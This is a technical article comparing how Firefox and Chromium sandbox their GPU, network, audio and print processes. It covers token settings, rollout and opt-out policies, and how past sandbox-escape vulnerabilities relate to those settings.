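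Mozilla nevertheless released the GPU sandbox with Firefox 110. In a support note, Mozilla explained that it did not know when a corrected version of the mouse program would be ready, and that the sandbox benefited all Firefox users. It acknowledged that this was "not the best result for all at this time". Mozilla told affected people how to change the program's option and linked to a beta version of the program, but did not suggest turning the sandbox off.

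Mozilla had decided differently in 2020, when it withdrew the sandbox over the same symptom. By 2023 the developers knew a cause, could name the affected program and could offer a remedy that left the sandbox on. The decision still caused problems for users, and Mozilla eventually marked 16 other reports as duplicates of the scrolling bug.

Mozilla's *Tighten GPU sandbox's filesystem access* restored the limits on file access in Firefox 111. Martin first had to reorganise the start-up code that locates Firefox's folders. Firefox 110, the first Release version with a GPU sandbox, thus appears to have shipped with the exception for the whole file system. Its sandbox restricted other things, such as messages to more privileged windows, but gave users' files little protection.

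### The stricter token of 2025

In 2025, Owen began testing the USER_LIMITED token for the GPU process on Nightly, to find out whether it still caused the problems that users had reported in an earlier trial. It took him four tries to make the change stick:

| Try | Firefox version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | Reverted because of crashes while loading fonts |
| 2 | 141 | Reverted on request, with the font problem unsolved |
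| 3 | Not recorded | Reverted after an automated test failed |
| 4 | 144 | Stayed on Nightly |

The first attempt also slowed Firefox's start-up tests on Windows. The time until the first window appeared rose by 122 percent, session restore time by 104 percent and the time until the home page first displayed by 90 percent. After the revert, the time to the first window fell from 726 to 321 milliseconds. Only machines with hardware rendering were affected, according to Mozilla's *Use USER_LIMITED for the Windows GPU process sandbox on Nightly*, so the new token was probably delaying the setup of the graphics card. The slowdown resembles the slow session restore of 2019, but nobody in the discussion identified the cause.

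The font crashes, like the missing Adobe fonts on macOS, came from a mismatch between processes. Windows has a standard folder for fonts that belong to a single user, but some people keep fonts elsewhere, often through a font manager. Content processes could not read those fonts, so web pages normally didn't use them. Drop-down lists were an exception because the parent process still laid them out and could read all the user's fonts. If it chose a font that the GPU process was not allowed to open, the text came out garbled or the GPU process crashed.

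Moving the layout of drop-down lists to the content process would have removed the disagreement, but Owen did not think this was simple, if it was possible at all. He instead let the GPU process read the user's font files outside the standard folder, as Mozilla's *User fonts in Users folder, but not windows user font one, can* describes. Firefox takes the locations of these files from a Windows registry key. An attacker could try to make a private file readable by adding it to that key, but would already need the rights of the user, the system or an administrator to write there.

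This exception is narrower than Mozilla's earlier macOS rule, which covered any file with a font extension. It also relies on a list that Windows already maintains, so Mozilla does not need to know which font managers exist.

Two Nightly users still had font-related crashes, each of a different kind. Two cases were too few to show whether such crashes would be more widespread, so in Mozilla's *Use USER_LIMITED for the Windows GPU process sandbox on early Beta*, Owen extended the token to the early Beta builds of Firefox 146, which had a larger audience.

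USER_LIMITED does not appear to have reached Release. In June 2026, about seven months after the early Beta change, Mozilla's record of the work still listed no further step, so Release users probably still have the looser level 1 token. USER_LIMITED removes access to files in the user's folder, which is why Owen had to add the font rule. The GPU process on Release can presumably still read those files.

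### Chromium's GPU process on Windows

Chromium already sandboxed its GPU process when Mozilla began sandboxing Firefox's. While reviewing the first Firefox patch in 2017, Owen noted that Chromium's GPU process seemed to run with the USER_LIMITED token, at low integrity, and in a job object with exceptions for nearly everything. Firefox's GPU process got the USER_LIMITED token in Nightly eight years later.

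Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* (2020) confirms the token and the integrity level for Chrome 80. It describes a built-in page that lists each running process with its restrictions. Chromium explains that the GPU process deals with the Windows graphics system and may need more access.

In other respects the GPU process was surprisingly similar to a content process. The page also shows a code for each process's mitigations, and the codes for the two kinds of process differed only in the digit for Win32k lockdown. The GPU process cannot use this lockdown because it has to work with windows and the display, so an attacker who takes it over can still reach the win32k.sys driver.

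A comparison of the Windows settings shows how much looser both GPU sandboxes are:

| Restriction | Chromium content process | Chromium GPU process | Firefox GPU process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | USER_LOCKDOWN | USER_LIMITED in 2020 | USER_LIMITED on Nightly and early Beta, looser on Release |
| Integrity after start-up | Untrusted | Low | Low |
| Job object | Full restrictions | Exceptions for nearly everything in 2017 | None in 2020 |

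In version 139, Chromium's *sandbox_win.cc*, the code that assembles these policies, also applied some restrictions to every sandboxed process from the moment it started. They block libraries from network locations, libraries with a low integrity label, and non-system fonts. The label rule is useful for a low-integrity process because it stops an attacker from writing a library to a folder the process can change and then loading it.

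Another rule, which takes effect after start-up, allows most sandboxed processes, including the GPU process, to load only libraries signed by Microsoft. The delay gives a process that depends on a graphics card maker's code time to load other libraries first, but it does not help with anything the driver tries to load later. Loading early works only if the process never has to repeat the step, a limitation Anderson had raised for Firefox.

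Chromium also unloads a dozen third-party libraries from its sandboxed processes before the libraries can run any code. Its developers know or strongly suspect that these libraries crash content processes. They include parts of a Bluetooth driver, an antivirus product and RealPlayer.

This code applies two settings only to the GPU process. One locks down the default permissions on objects the process creates, which other process types get through a standard policy. The other adds a random identity to the list used for the second access check. Together, the settings presumably let the GPU process still open its own objects through the random identity, while blocking other confined processes, which lack that identity.

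Chromium sets the GPU process's memory limit according to how much memory the computer has. The limit is 8 gigabytes on computers with up to 16 gigabytes and rises in steps to 64 gigabytes on those with more than 64. Content processes may use up to a terabyte, so the memory limit depends little on how strict the token is.

Chromium 139 does not run its GPU process in an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox in which a process can reach only resources open to its container or to a capability it holds. Chromium supports AppContainers for several other process types, but its code returns an "unsupported" error if a developer requests one for the GPU process. The source file does not show whether Google ever tried it. One supported type is the process that composes images for virtual-reality headsets. Like Firefox, Chromium thus keeps headset code apart from ordinary graphics, and it can give the headset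 process extra capabilities without loosening the GPU sandbox.

### Where Chromium leaves the GPU process unsandboxed

Chromium does not confine the GPU process on every platform. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform* lists the following defaults for the Stable channel:

| Platform | GPU process |
|---|---|
| Windows, macOS, ChromeOS, Fuchsia | Sandboxed |
| Android | Unsandboxed |
| Linux other than ChromeOS | Unsandboxed |

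Chromium's developers last updated the document for version 128, and it still listed these defaults in December 2025. The developers change an entry in its table only after all Stable users have the stricter setting, so the table would not show a partial rollout.

Leaving the GPU process unsandboxed matters most on desktop Linux, where the process holds the graphics driver and, on systems that use X, the connection to the X server. An attacker who breaks into the GPU process from a content process could use that connection to spy on other programs. On Android, the operating system confines each app, so an unsandboxed GPU process has only the browser app's rights.

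The gap also affects how Chromium's developers rate security bugs, because they judge each bug by the least-sandboxed platform on which it occurs. If a flaw in the GPU process affects both Windows and Android, they treat it as a flaw in an unsandboxed process, even though Windows users have some protection.

Chromium's document doesn't explain why the sandboxes are missing, but the variety of drivers is a likely reason. Google decides which hardware and drivers a ChromeOS device uses, so its developers can test a policy on a known set of machines. A desktop Linux user can combine almost any graphics card, driver version and distribution. Jed Davis ran into the same problem when he worked on Firefox's `ioctl` restriction.

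The rest of the table offers mixed evidence for this explanation. The process that runs machine-learning models on the user's device lacks a sandbox on exactly the same platforms as the GPU process. It may also depend on graphics hardware, which would fit the explanation. But the separate processes for hardware video decoding and encoding also need drivers, and they have sandboxes on Linux. Dependence on a driver therefore does not rule out a sandbox on Linux, although a process that handles only video may need far fewer permissions than one that draws the whole browser.

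## Confining Chromium's utility processes one service at a time

Chromium's developers choose sandbox restrictions separately for each service, whereas Firefox raises the level of all its content processes together. Chromium can therefore sandbox video decoding on Linux while the GPU process there runs unsandboxed, and its developers can tighten the process that decodes images without waiting for the one that plays sound. But a service that is difficult to sandbox can lag behind for years. The network service, which fetches what the browser loads, had its first sandbox tests in 2019 and still had no default sandbox on Windows, Linux or Android at the end of 2025.

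### How a service gets its sandbox

Utility processes exchange messages with the rest of the browser through Mojo, Chromium's message system. Developers declare the messages a service accepts in an interface definition. *Add [ServiceSandbox=type] attribute to mojom interfaces* (Gough, 2021) let them name the service's sandbox type there too. If the line above an interface contains `ServiceSandbox=sandbox.mojom.Sandbox.kService`, Chromium starts that service in the `kService` sandbox.

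Previously, the code that launched a service could choose its sandbox through an option. Chromium's *Specify Audio and Network sandboxes in mojo* removed this option, so developers can no longer pick a looser sandbox by mistake. The audio and network services are exceptions. The launching code first checks whether to apply their sandboxes, because an administrator's policy or a Chromium feature flag can turn them off.

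Chromium (2021) defines 31 sandbox types, some of them for only one operating system. These five show the range:

| Type | What runs in it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| `kService` | Decoders and other services that only compute | Use a few operating-system services |
| `kUtility` | General helpers | Somewhat more on some platforms, such as creating executable code on Windows |
| `kProxyResolver` | The lookup of the system's proxy settings | Use the proxy interfaces of Windows or macOS |
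| `kMediaFoundationCdm` | Decryption of protected video on Windows | Reach the internet and private networks, and use COM and other Windows services |
| `kNoSandbox` | Mostly code that deals with third-party software | Everything the parent process may do |

The last type still helps stability because it runs in a separate process, so a third-party library can crash without crashing the whole browser.

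Chromium's developers recommend `kService` for any service that can work in it. Several other sandbox types are `kUtility` with one addition, such as permission to load a speech-recognition library or to use macOS's shared graphics memory. Each addition has its own type, so other services don't receive it.

Each type maps to a policy on each platform, and types can share a policy. On-device translation needs its own type on macOS, Linux and ChromeOS, but on Windows it runs in `kService`. Hardware video decoding and encoding use the GPU process's policy for now, although encoding should have a tighter one, according to a comment in the code.

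Drivers can also force Chromium to use separate sandbox types for related processes. On Windows, Chromium runs on-device machine-learning models in a strict form of AppContainer, the capability-based sandbox. Drivers for hardware accelerators do not work in it, so the process that compiles models for this hardware has a second sandbox type without AppContainer.

### Why the network service is hard to confine

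The network service handles the browser's traffic and stores its cookies and cached files. In Chrome 80, it ran on Windows without a sandbox. An attacker who used a malicious server's reply to take it over would have gained the user's full rights.

A process in an AppContainer has no network access unless it holds a capability for it. For most services, this makes the container a good way to cut them off from the network. The network service obviously needs that access, and Chromium gives its container five capabilities in addition to the basic ones for reading the registry and the browser's program files:

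| Capability | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Internet client | Connections to the internet |
| Private network client and server | Connections within a home or office network |
| Enterprise authentication | Signing in to an organisation's servers with the user's Windows account |
| Identity services | Windows' account services |
| Cryptographic services | Windows' services for keys and certificates |

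A sandbox with these capabilities can still keep an attacker away from the user's documents and other programs, but not from the cookies, because the service has to read them. The same is true on macOS, where Chromium always sandboxes the service. In its platform table, Chromium counts a process as sandboxed even if it holds important credentials or data from several websites.

Security software is another obstacle. Many companies use data-loss-prevention software to stop confidential files from leaving their network, and some of these products inject code into Chrome's processes. The network service is a useful place for such code because the traffic passes through it. In its notes for administrators, Google warned that the sandbox might stop third-party code from tampering with the service, which could cause compatibility problems.

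Some of these problems would follow from rules that Chromium already applies to its other sandboxed processes. According to Chromium, one Windows mitigation blocks several ways of injecting code, including Winsock layered service providers, which are libraries that third-party programs use to inspect or change network traffic. Content processes don't need these libraries because they don't make their own connections, but the same block in the network service could disable a company's traffic filter.

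### What had to move first

The network service has to determine which proxy server to use for each address. Some organisations supply a script for this, so the browser has to run JavaScript to make a connection. Chromium moved this work to a separate process early. In February 2020, according to Chromium, this V8 Proxy Resolver process had the USER_LOCKDOWN token and an untrusted integrity label, the same as a content process, while the network service had no sandbox.

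Chromium also created a separate process that gets proxy settings from the operating system. On Windows, this process has capabilities for managing services and detecting changes to company policy. Moving the lookup out of the network service, which is larger and more exposed, let Chromium omit these capabilities from that service's container. In version 139, the separate process existed only on Windows. Chromium has since extended the process's sandbox type to macOS.

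The stored data was harder to move. Developers originally planned to use LPAC (Less Privileged App Container), the stricter form of AppContainer. An LPAC process can open a file only if the file's permissions grant access to that process's container or to all LPAC containers. Windows' system files already have such permissions. Chrome's installer has to set them on the browser's program files, and something also has to set them on the user's data.

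The network service used to keep its files in the user's profile folder, next to files it has no reason to read. If Chromium had given the container access to the whole folder, the sandbox would have protected little of the profile. Chromium's *Reland "Permit migration of network service data to a subdirectory"* prepared for moving the service's files to a separate folder. It was a reland because an earlier version of the change had been reverted.

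The new version let the browser specify both the old and new data locations, and made it an error to turn on the LPAC sandbox without specifying the old one. It left moving the data to later changes. Splitting the work was sensible, because a failed move could sign a user out of every website.

The move probably explains part of the difference between Windows and macOS. A macOS sandbox profile can name the folders a process may use, so file permissions don't have to change. This doesn't explain why the sandbox remains off on Linux, where it also works from a list of paths.

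The service also has to detect when the computer joins or loses a network. Inside the sandbox, Chromium does this with a Windows function introduced in Windows 10 version 20H1. On older versions, a sandboxed service would not detect these changes, so Chromium leaves it unsandboxed.

### The network rollout since 2019

In June 2019, *Enable Network Service Sandbox on the bots* (Harris, 2019) turned on the network service sandbox for Chromium's automated test machines. Three years later, it was still off by default in the version 103 source code (Chromium, 2017).

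Google then announced dates but did not keep them. Windows Report's *Chrome strengthens security on Windows* gave Chrome 122 as the target in February 2024, but Google's notes for Chrome 123 gave version 124. In November, Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2024) for version 131 still listed the sandbox as an upcoming change. Chromium's *features.cc* (2017) shows that the sandbox was off by default in version 139.

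Some of the delay came from computers with ARM64 processors, on which the sandboxed service failed to start. Chromium's developers turned the sandbox off there while they looked for the cause. They turned it back on when they thought they had fixed the fault, then off again in July 2024, giving the reason "Not all bots are fixed yet". In late 2025, the code still excluded these machines, though a comment marked the exclusion as temporary. The exclusion also applied to versions of Chrome built for Intel and AMD processors when they ran on ARM64 machines.

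Late in 2025, Harris made the network sandbox the default on all other supported Windows machines "in preparation for the full launch". He reverted the change on 8 December. *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"* (Harris, 2025) gives only a bug number as the reason, so it isn't clear whether the fault affected users or only tests.

Google's plans after the withdrawal are uncertain. Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), published seven weeks later, do not list the sandbox among upcoming changes. In May 2026, Chromium's platform table still listed the network service as unsandboxed on Windows, Linux and Android. Some users may have the sandbox, since the table does not show partial rollouts. Users can check at `chrome://sandbox`, where the network service appears as "Network" if it is sandboxed and "Not Sandboxed" if it is not.

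The sandbox that Harris tried to launch was also looser than planned. In the version of the code with the new default, Chromium ran the service in an ordinary AppContainer, which can open more files than an LPAC. The LPAC had become a separate option and was off. A rule that would have blocked libraries without Microsoft's signature from the moment the process started was also off, so code could be injected in the short time before the usual signature rule took effect.

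On Linux, Chromium already has a system-call filter and a list of permitted file paths for the network service. Each has its own switch, and both switches are on by default, but they have no effect until someone enables the sandbox as a whole, which is off by default. If a developer enables the sandbox and turns off the filter's switch, Chromium still installs a filter, but one that allows every call. The file list works the same way. A developer can therefore tell whether a fault comes from the filtering mechanism or from a rule that is too strict.

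### Audio and printing

The audio service had a sandbox while the network service still had none, but the sandbox was loose. In Chrome 80 on Windows, the audio process ran with a "Restricted Non Admin" token, at low integrity and without Win32k lockdown. Its sandbox was stricter than a content process's in one respect, because it prevented the audio process from creating new executable code.

Other companies' code was again part of the reason for the looser settings. According to the Chromium source file *utility sandbox delegate win*, the audio policy accommodates software such as AppLocker, a Windows feature that lets administrators control which programs may run. It also lets audio drivers read the properties of sound devices. Chromium's developers still released the sandbox on all platforms, and they wrote in 2020 that they aimed to tighten such sandboxes gradually. Even a loose sandbox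 gives users some protection in the meantime. The network service had only the user's ordinary Windows permissions while its developers prepared a stricter design.

Printing involves both untrusted documents and third-party drivers, and Chromium handles them in different processes. The print compositor assembles PDF and XPS documents, which may contain material from a malicious page. The print backend communicates with the operating system's printer drivers. An attacker who exploits the compositor is therefore not in the process that has access to the drivers. On Windows, PDF conversion has a third sandbox type, which is `kUtility` plus a patch that Chromium applies to GDI, Windows' older drawing interface, as the process starts.

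Chromium's table lists both the compositor and the backend as sandboxed on all platforms that have them. The developers have since written an LPAC policy for the compositor on Windows, with capabilities for printing and COM. This extra layer was off by default in late 2025.

### Opt-outs for administrators

A company may be unable to update its security software as quickly as Chrome changes, so Google offers policies, which are settings that an administrator can apply to all the organisation's browsers. Chromium's *Policy Settings in Chrome* advises developers to create a policy when they launch a feature, so that administrators can turn it off, or when they remove a feature, so that companies have more time to adapt. In its security guide for companies, Google says it leaves the choice to administrators where usability and security conflict.

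The policies that affect Chromium's sandboxes cover one kind of process each:

| Process | What an administrator can do | Default without a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Turn the sandbox off with `NetworkServiceSandboxEnabled` | Varies by version, platform and current trials |
| Audio service | Turn the sandbox off | Sandboxed |
| Print compositor on Windows | Keep it out of the LPAC | Not in an LPAC in late 2025 |
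| Content process | Forbid new executable code | Allowed, for JavaScript and WebAssembly |

The network policy exists for companies whose software interferes with the sandbox. Microsoft's Chromium-based Edge browser has a policy with the same name. Windows Central's *Microsoft Edge Dev now lets you disable Network Service Sandbox* reports that the Edge policy arrived in a test build of version 102, so administrators could opt out years before Google's planned launch in Chrome. Microsoft warns that turning the sandbox off exposes users to more security risks. The setting applies to the whole browser rather than to one user profile, and changes take effect only after a restart.

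These policies are less precise than Firefox's exceptions for single folders or system calls. To let a data-loss-prevention product load one library, an administrator has to remove the network service's whole sandbox. But content processes keep theirs, which makes the policy much safer than `--no-sandbox`, a command-line option that removes the sandbox from every process. Other companies sometimes recommend that option on their support pages, but Chromium's developers advise against it and ask users to report the incompatible product to its maker.

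The policy for content processes, by contrast, makes the sandbox stricter. If a content process doesn't compile JavaScript while the page runs, Chromium can apply Arbitrary Code Guard to it. Google offers a similar choice with extra memory-safety checks, introduced in Chrome 131. Google leaves them off by default because it expects them to slow the browser down, but a company that cares more about security can turn them on.

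Google often schedules the removal of a compatibility policy in advance. For example, in Chrome 114 it introduced a policy that let companies block a change to how pages inherit their base address, and scheduled the policy's removal for Chrome 125. These dates can change, as when Google extended a cookie policy from Chrome 79, then planned to remove it in Chrome 128. When Google announced the network sandbox for Chrome 124, it did not give a removal date for the opt-out. A date would have put pressure on the makers of incompatible software, but it would have had little effect while the launch kept being delayed.

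### From 1 percent of users to the default

Google releases new versions of Chrome separately from the new features in them. A new version reaches users over days or weeks. *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), for example, gives this schedule for a build of Chrome 150 with 27 security fixes. A new version can already include the code for a new restriction, but with the restriction switched off.

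A feature flag in the source code sets the default, but Google can override it for a random share of users in a field trial, as it did with the second stage of Win32k lockdown. New sandbox rules reach the Canary, Dev and Beta channels first. On Stable, Google often starts with 1 percent of users and raises the share if it finds no serious problems. A Chrome search feature, for example, went to 1 percent of desktop users in version 126 and to everyone in 127.

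A 1 percent trial is good at finding faults that affect many machines. Users in the trial run the same browser version as the comparison group, so Google can trace a rise in crashes to the new feature. The trial is worse at finding conflicts with company software, because few machines in a random sample may run a given product, and a traffic filter that silently stops working won't show up in crash counts.

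For changes that might conflict with such software, Google gives administrators time to test. In Chrome 129, it added a new way of signing web apps on macOS behind a flag, which companies could turn on to check whether their security tools still worked. In Chrome 131, Google began rolling the new method out to 1 percent of Stable users. Administrators whose tools failed could turn it off by policy, and Google told them to remove that setting once they had updated the tools. Google also gave administrators instructions for trying the network sandbox early and a policy for turning it off.

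The default in the source code changes late in this process. That change also affects people who build their own browser from Chromium's code and are not part of Google's trials. Harris described his 2025 change as preparation for the full launch, which fits this order, but the change was withdrawn, which shows that even a late step can fail.

Developers sometimes keep an emergency off switch for a restriction after it has become the default. Since Chrome 62, all sandboxed processes had been allowed to load only libraries signed by Microsoft. In March 2018, MacNeil (2018), in *[Windows Sandbox] Remove temp emergency-off switch*, deleted the switch that could still turn this restriction off. Version 103 contained a similar switch for another new Windows mitigation, but by late 2025 that switch was no longer in the same file.

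Other flags in that file are still off by default. They include an AppContainer for content processes, stricter checks on handles, a limit on sharing processor cores under recent versions of Windows 11, and an experimental GPU sandbox for Android. Chromium's developers can keep such code in every release and test it on some machines for years, as they have with the network sandbox, before deciding whether to turn it on for most users.

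## What the looser settings cost in security

When developers delay a restriction, they spare some users a broken feature. The delay does harm only if an attacker finds a flaw that the restriction would have made useless. For a few flaws, researchers recorded enough detail to show which setting determined whether an attack succeeded. Other attacks went through the parent process, and a stricter sandbox level would not have stopped them.

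### One setting on many processes

Until Firefox 76, content processes on Windows ran at level 5, with the USER_LIMITED token and low integrity. Forshaw pointed out that Chrome used effectively the same settings for its GPU process. Chrome normally runs only one GPU process, but Firefox runs several content processes and often starts another when the user opens a tab.

The number mattered because processes with these settings could open and control each other. Windows uses the default permissions list in a new process's token to decide who may open that process. In Firefox's content processes, this list included both the user's identity and RESTRICTED, so a request from another content process passed both access checks. Chrome's content processes could not open each other because their USER_LOCKDOWN token gave them too little access.

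A new content process briefly has more rights than one already running, because its first thread keeps a more privileged token until it calls `LowerToken()`. Without those extra rights, an attacker who controlled one process would gain little from a second. Forshaw demonstrated that such an attacker could exploit this period in the new process to escape the sandbox. Mozilla (2020) rated the flaw, CVE-2020-12388, critical.

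Mozilla already knew about the underlying weakness. In 2019, Niklas Baumstark warned in *Windows sandbox* that an attacker could move from an ordinary content process to the process for local files, which can read the whole disk. Bob Owen replied that Mozilla planned to solve this by moving content processes to untrusted integrity, but many of the obstacles to Win32k lockdown also applied to that change. Untrusted integrity reached Release about five years later, in Firefox 128.

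Owen then found a one-line change that locked down the default permissions. He thought it was unlikely to break anything, since sandboxed processes had no reason to open each other. Mozilla reverted it because of an audio fault, and also found that the change slowed Firefox down. Firefox 67 to 75 shipped without a fix.

When Owen stopped content processes from opening each other, he also stopped each one from opening itself. Some Windows services use a calling process's own token to open that process, so they refused requests from content processes.

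Forshaw (2020) reported the bug to Mozilla in *Firefox*, with a working escape and a 90-day deadline before publication. Owen now thought Mozilla might have to accept the slower performance. Forshaw, who also helps maintain Chromium's Windows sandbox, found a better solution, which was to give each process its own random identity and add it to both the process's permissions and the list used in the second access check. A process could then open itself, but neighbouring processes had different identities and failed the check. In Owen's tests, the audio and performance problems disappeared.

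Mozilla lists the locked-down permissions among level 6's features, so a user who went back to level 5 would presumably have lost this protection.

Users who run Firefox from a network drive needed a different fix. In that setup, Firefox's tokens have no second check, so the random identity has no effect, and Owen confirmed that the escape still worked. He blocked it by marking the user's identity as "deny only", which risked bringing back the earlier problems. Audio stopped working in his tests of the long-term support version 68 on Windows 7, and Mozilla accepted this. When a colleague asked whether affected organisations could lower the sandbox level, Owen said they could, but that Mozilla should not recommend it.

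An attacker in a Firefox content process could also have escaped the sandbox through another program. If Chrome was running, the attacker could have targeted its GPU process, so Forshaw turned on the same protection there in Chrome 83. Other programs built on Chromium needed it too. Even with that protection, he expected that someone with enough time would find another way out of a sandbox as loose as level 5.

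### The same flaws behind a stricter sandbox

A flaw in the sandbox code that Firefox shares with Chromium can show what the settings contribute to security. *Race condition in firefox!sandbox::SharedMemIPCServer::Init leading to relative out-of-bounds read/write* (mastho64, 2019) describes how a content process could interfere while the parent process was preparing memory to share with a new content process, making the parent use the wrong memory addresses.

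Firefox's content processes could reach this memory because they had the USER_LIMITED token and low integrity. Chrome prevented this by giving its content processes the USER_LOCKDOWN token and dropping them to untrusted integrity. Owen noted that the flaw was a way to corrupt the parent's data, which might lead to a complete escape but was not one in itself. Firefox 72 fixed it by sharing the memory only after the parent had finished preparing it.

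The flaw did not directly affect Chrome, but Will Harris of the Chromium team asked the researcher to report such problems to Chromium too. Other programs use Chromium's sandbox code, sometimes with looser settings, and he wanted all of them to get fixes quickly.

Forshaw (2020) found that Windows 10 version 1903 had broken some of the security guarantees that Chromium's sandbox relied on, and he used the flaw to escape from Chrome's GPU process. A real attacker would first have had to take over that process, which he considered slightly harder than taking over a content process. Firefox's content processes had the same settings as Chrome's GPU process, so a flaw in the code that handles web pages would have been enough there. Only Microsoft could fix Windows, but Chrome's stricter content sandbox made the flaw harder to use in the meantime.

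### The exploit chain that Win32k lockdown blocked

Chrome's content processes had Win32k lockdown from 2015, but the process that ran Flash did not. Files leaked in July 2015 from Hacking Team, a surveillance software vendor, contained an attack that exploited this gap. The attack used a flaw in Flash to take over the plugin's process and a win32k flaw to escape the sandbox.

Google closed this gap on Windows 10 in Chrome 54. Soon after the release, Forshaw reported that the ban on win32k calls had blocked the sandbox escape in an exploit chain that attackers were already using. A stricter token might not have stopped it, because an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can bypass the kernel's token checks.

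The lockdown did not stop the attackers from running code inside the confined process, the first step of the chain. It also left older Windows versions unprotected, and Firefox's content processes had no such lockdown until 2022.

Microsoft's Edge browser used a filter that blocked only some win32k calls. Microsoft said the filter would stop every observed use of the exploit, but Forshaw could not tell whether it fully blocked the flaw. He preferred to block all win32k calls, because an attacker might find another bug in those the filter allowed.

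There is no public count of the attacks that each restriction or sandbox level has prevented. Forshaw called this chain the lockdown's first public success and wondered how many others had stayed secret. A failed escape may look like an ordinary crash. Attackers can also test their code against the current browser and abandon an exploit that no longer works before anyone else sees it. The 2016 case shows that the lockdown stopped a real attack, but not how often this happens or how much protection each Firefox level adds.

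### A handle from the parent process

In March 2025, the security company Kaspersky discovered attacks that used CVE-2025-2783, a flaw in Chrome on Windows. Help Net Security's *Critical Firefox, Tor Browser sandbox escape flaw fixed (CVE-2025-2857)* places the Chrome flaw in Mojo, Chromium's message system. According to heise online's *Firefox*, victims only had to click a link in a phishing email for the page to infect their computers. Security Affairs reported that the targets were organisations in Russia.

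Firefox's developers then checked their own message code and found a similar mistake, CVE-2025-2857. Mozilla (2025) explained that a compromised child process could make the parent return an "unintentionally powerful handle". Mozilla had earlier written that attackers could "confuse the parent process", a description preserved in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2025-2857*, 2025). Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 136.0.4 and knew of no attacks that had used it against Firefox.

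A stricter sandbox level would almost certainly not have stopped this escape. The parent process gave the child a handle that already carried the access rights, so the child could use it no matter how few privileges its own token had.

The affected versions support this explanation. Mozilla also had to fix the long-term support versions 115 and 128. Version 115 defaulted to level 6 because level 7 didn't exist yet, version 128 had level 7, and Firefox 136 probably had level 8, so the flaw was present at two or three levels. Attackers escaped Chrome's sandbox through the original flaw even though Chrome's content processes had a stricter token than Firefox's.

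Developers can prevent such escapes by checking more carefully which handles the parent returns, or by reducing the number of requests it accepts.

### Sorting the escapes of 2026

Most of the escapes that Mozilla fixed in 2026 seem to have more in common with the handle flaw than with the weakness in level 5. The table sorts 13 Firefox flaws and one Chrome flaw that the browsers' makers or vulnerability databases describe as sandbox escapes:

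| Fault | Component | Flaws | Would a stricter content sandbox have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error in general browser code | Telemetry (2), XPCOM (2), accessibility, DOM | 6 | Probably not |
| Memory error in drawing code | WebRender, Canvas 2D | 2 | Probably not, but a stricter GPU sandbox might have limited the damage |
| Unspecified fault in a browser feature | IndexedDB, Responsive Design Mode, Profile Backup | 3 | Probably not |
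| Unspecified fault on Android | Firefox and Firefox Focus | 1 | Unclear |
| Unspecified fault in the sandbox | Process Sandboxing | 1 | Possibly |
| Faulty implementation in Chrome on macOS | Network | 1 | Probably not |

Mozilla (2026) fixed six of these flaws in Firefox 149. Four others date from Firefox 148, for which Mozilla (2026) published an advisory in February. They affected IndexedDB, a storage interface for web pages (NVD's *CVE-2026-2768* (2026)); telemetry, which collects usage data (NVD's *CVE-2026-2776* (2026)); the DOM code, which represents a page's contents (Rapid7's *MFSA2026-13 Firefox* (2026)); and WebRender (Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-2760*).

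In May, Mozilla fixed the Android flaw in Firefox 151 (Mozilla, 2026) and the Profile Backup flaw in a long-term support version (Mozilla, 2026). The security company Averlon covers the sandbox flaw in Firefox 152 in *CVE-2026-12296* and the Chrome flaw in *CVE-2026-17856*.

The sorting is partly guesswork, because these descriptions name a component and sometimes a type of error, but not the process that ran the faulty code. A memory error that gives an attacker control only of a content process is not an escape, so if Mozilla calls a memory error an escape, the faulty code probably ran in a process with more rights, such as the parent. In that case, a weaker token for the content process would not have fixed the error.

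Firefox runs WebRender and Canvas 2D commands in the GPU process where it has one. An attacker who exploits a flaw there gets that process's rights. Release users on Windows probably still have the looser GPU token, so a stricter GPU setting could reduce the harm from some of these flaws.

The flaw in Process Sandboxing is the most likely to involve a setting, but the component's name isn't enough to confirm that. Mozilla filed CVE-2020-12388, which depended on permissions, under the same component as the 2019 shared-memory flaw, which was a mistake in the parent process's code.

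A list of escapes also tends to understate the value of strict settings, because developers may never describe a bug as an escape if a restriction makes it useless to attackers. And a single Chrome flaw is too little evidence to compare the browsers.

The number of flaws fixed in 2026 is also a poor measure of the sandbox's safety, because AI-assisted searches have uncovered many that had gone unnoticed. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) reports that testing with Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, found hundreds of hidden vulnerabilities. Mozilla's Firefox 149 advisory credits researchers who used Claude with finding six flaws, none of which it describes as a sandbox escape. A rise in reported flaws may therefore mean that developers are searching better, and each flaw they fix leaves attackers with fewer to use.

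### How a missing sandbox makes a bug more severe

Under Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, a bug is Critical if it lets an attacker read or change things on the computer with the user's full rights. The same memory error in the GPU process can therefore receive two ratings, depending on whether the process has a sandbox:

| GPU process | Rating if a web page can trigger the bug directly | Target for getting a fix to all users |
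|---|---|---|
| Unsandboxed | Critical | Under 30 days |
| Sandboxed | High | Under 60 days |

Chromium's developers rate a bug by the least-sandboxed platform it affects. They rate a GPU bug that occurs on both Windows and Linux as Critical because the sandbox is missing on Linux, and they allow themselves half as much time to fix it as they would if Linux had the sandbox. They don't lower a bug's rating just because it affects only some users.

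The higher rating also makes sense on Android, even though the operating system confines the whole browser. According to Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*, the unsandboxed GPU process runs under the same user ID as the browser process, while each sandboxed process gets its own temporary ID. An attacker who takes over the GPU process can therefore probably reach the browser's data.

Extra confinement can lower a bug's severity rating further. On macOS, the compiler for Apple's Metal graphics shaders runs in its own sandboxed process, which can send only a few kinds of message to the GPU process, so a compiler bug that would otherwise be rated High is rated Medium.

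Chromium normally rates a sandbox escape High instead of Critical if attackers must first take over a content process. Rapid7's *MFSA2025-19 Firefox* (2025) lists CVE-2025-2783 as High, while Mozilla rated the similar Firefox flaw critical. The difference doesn't mean that the Firefox flaw was more dangerous. Chromium's developers aim to fix a flaw within seven days if attackers are already using it, whatever its rating.

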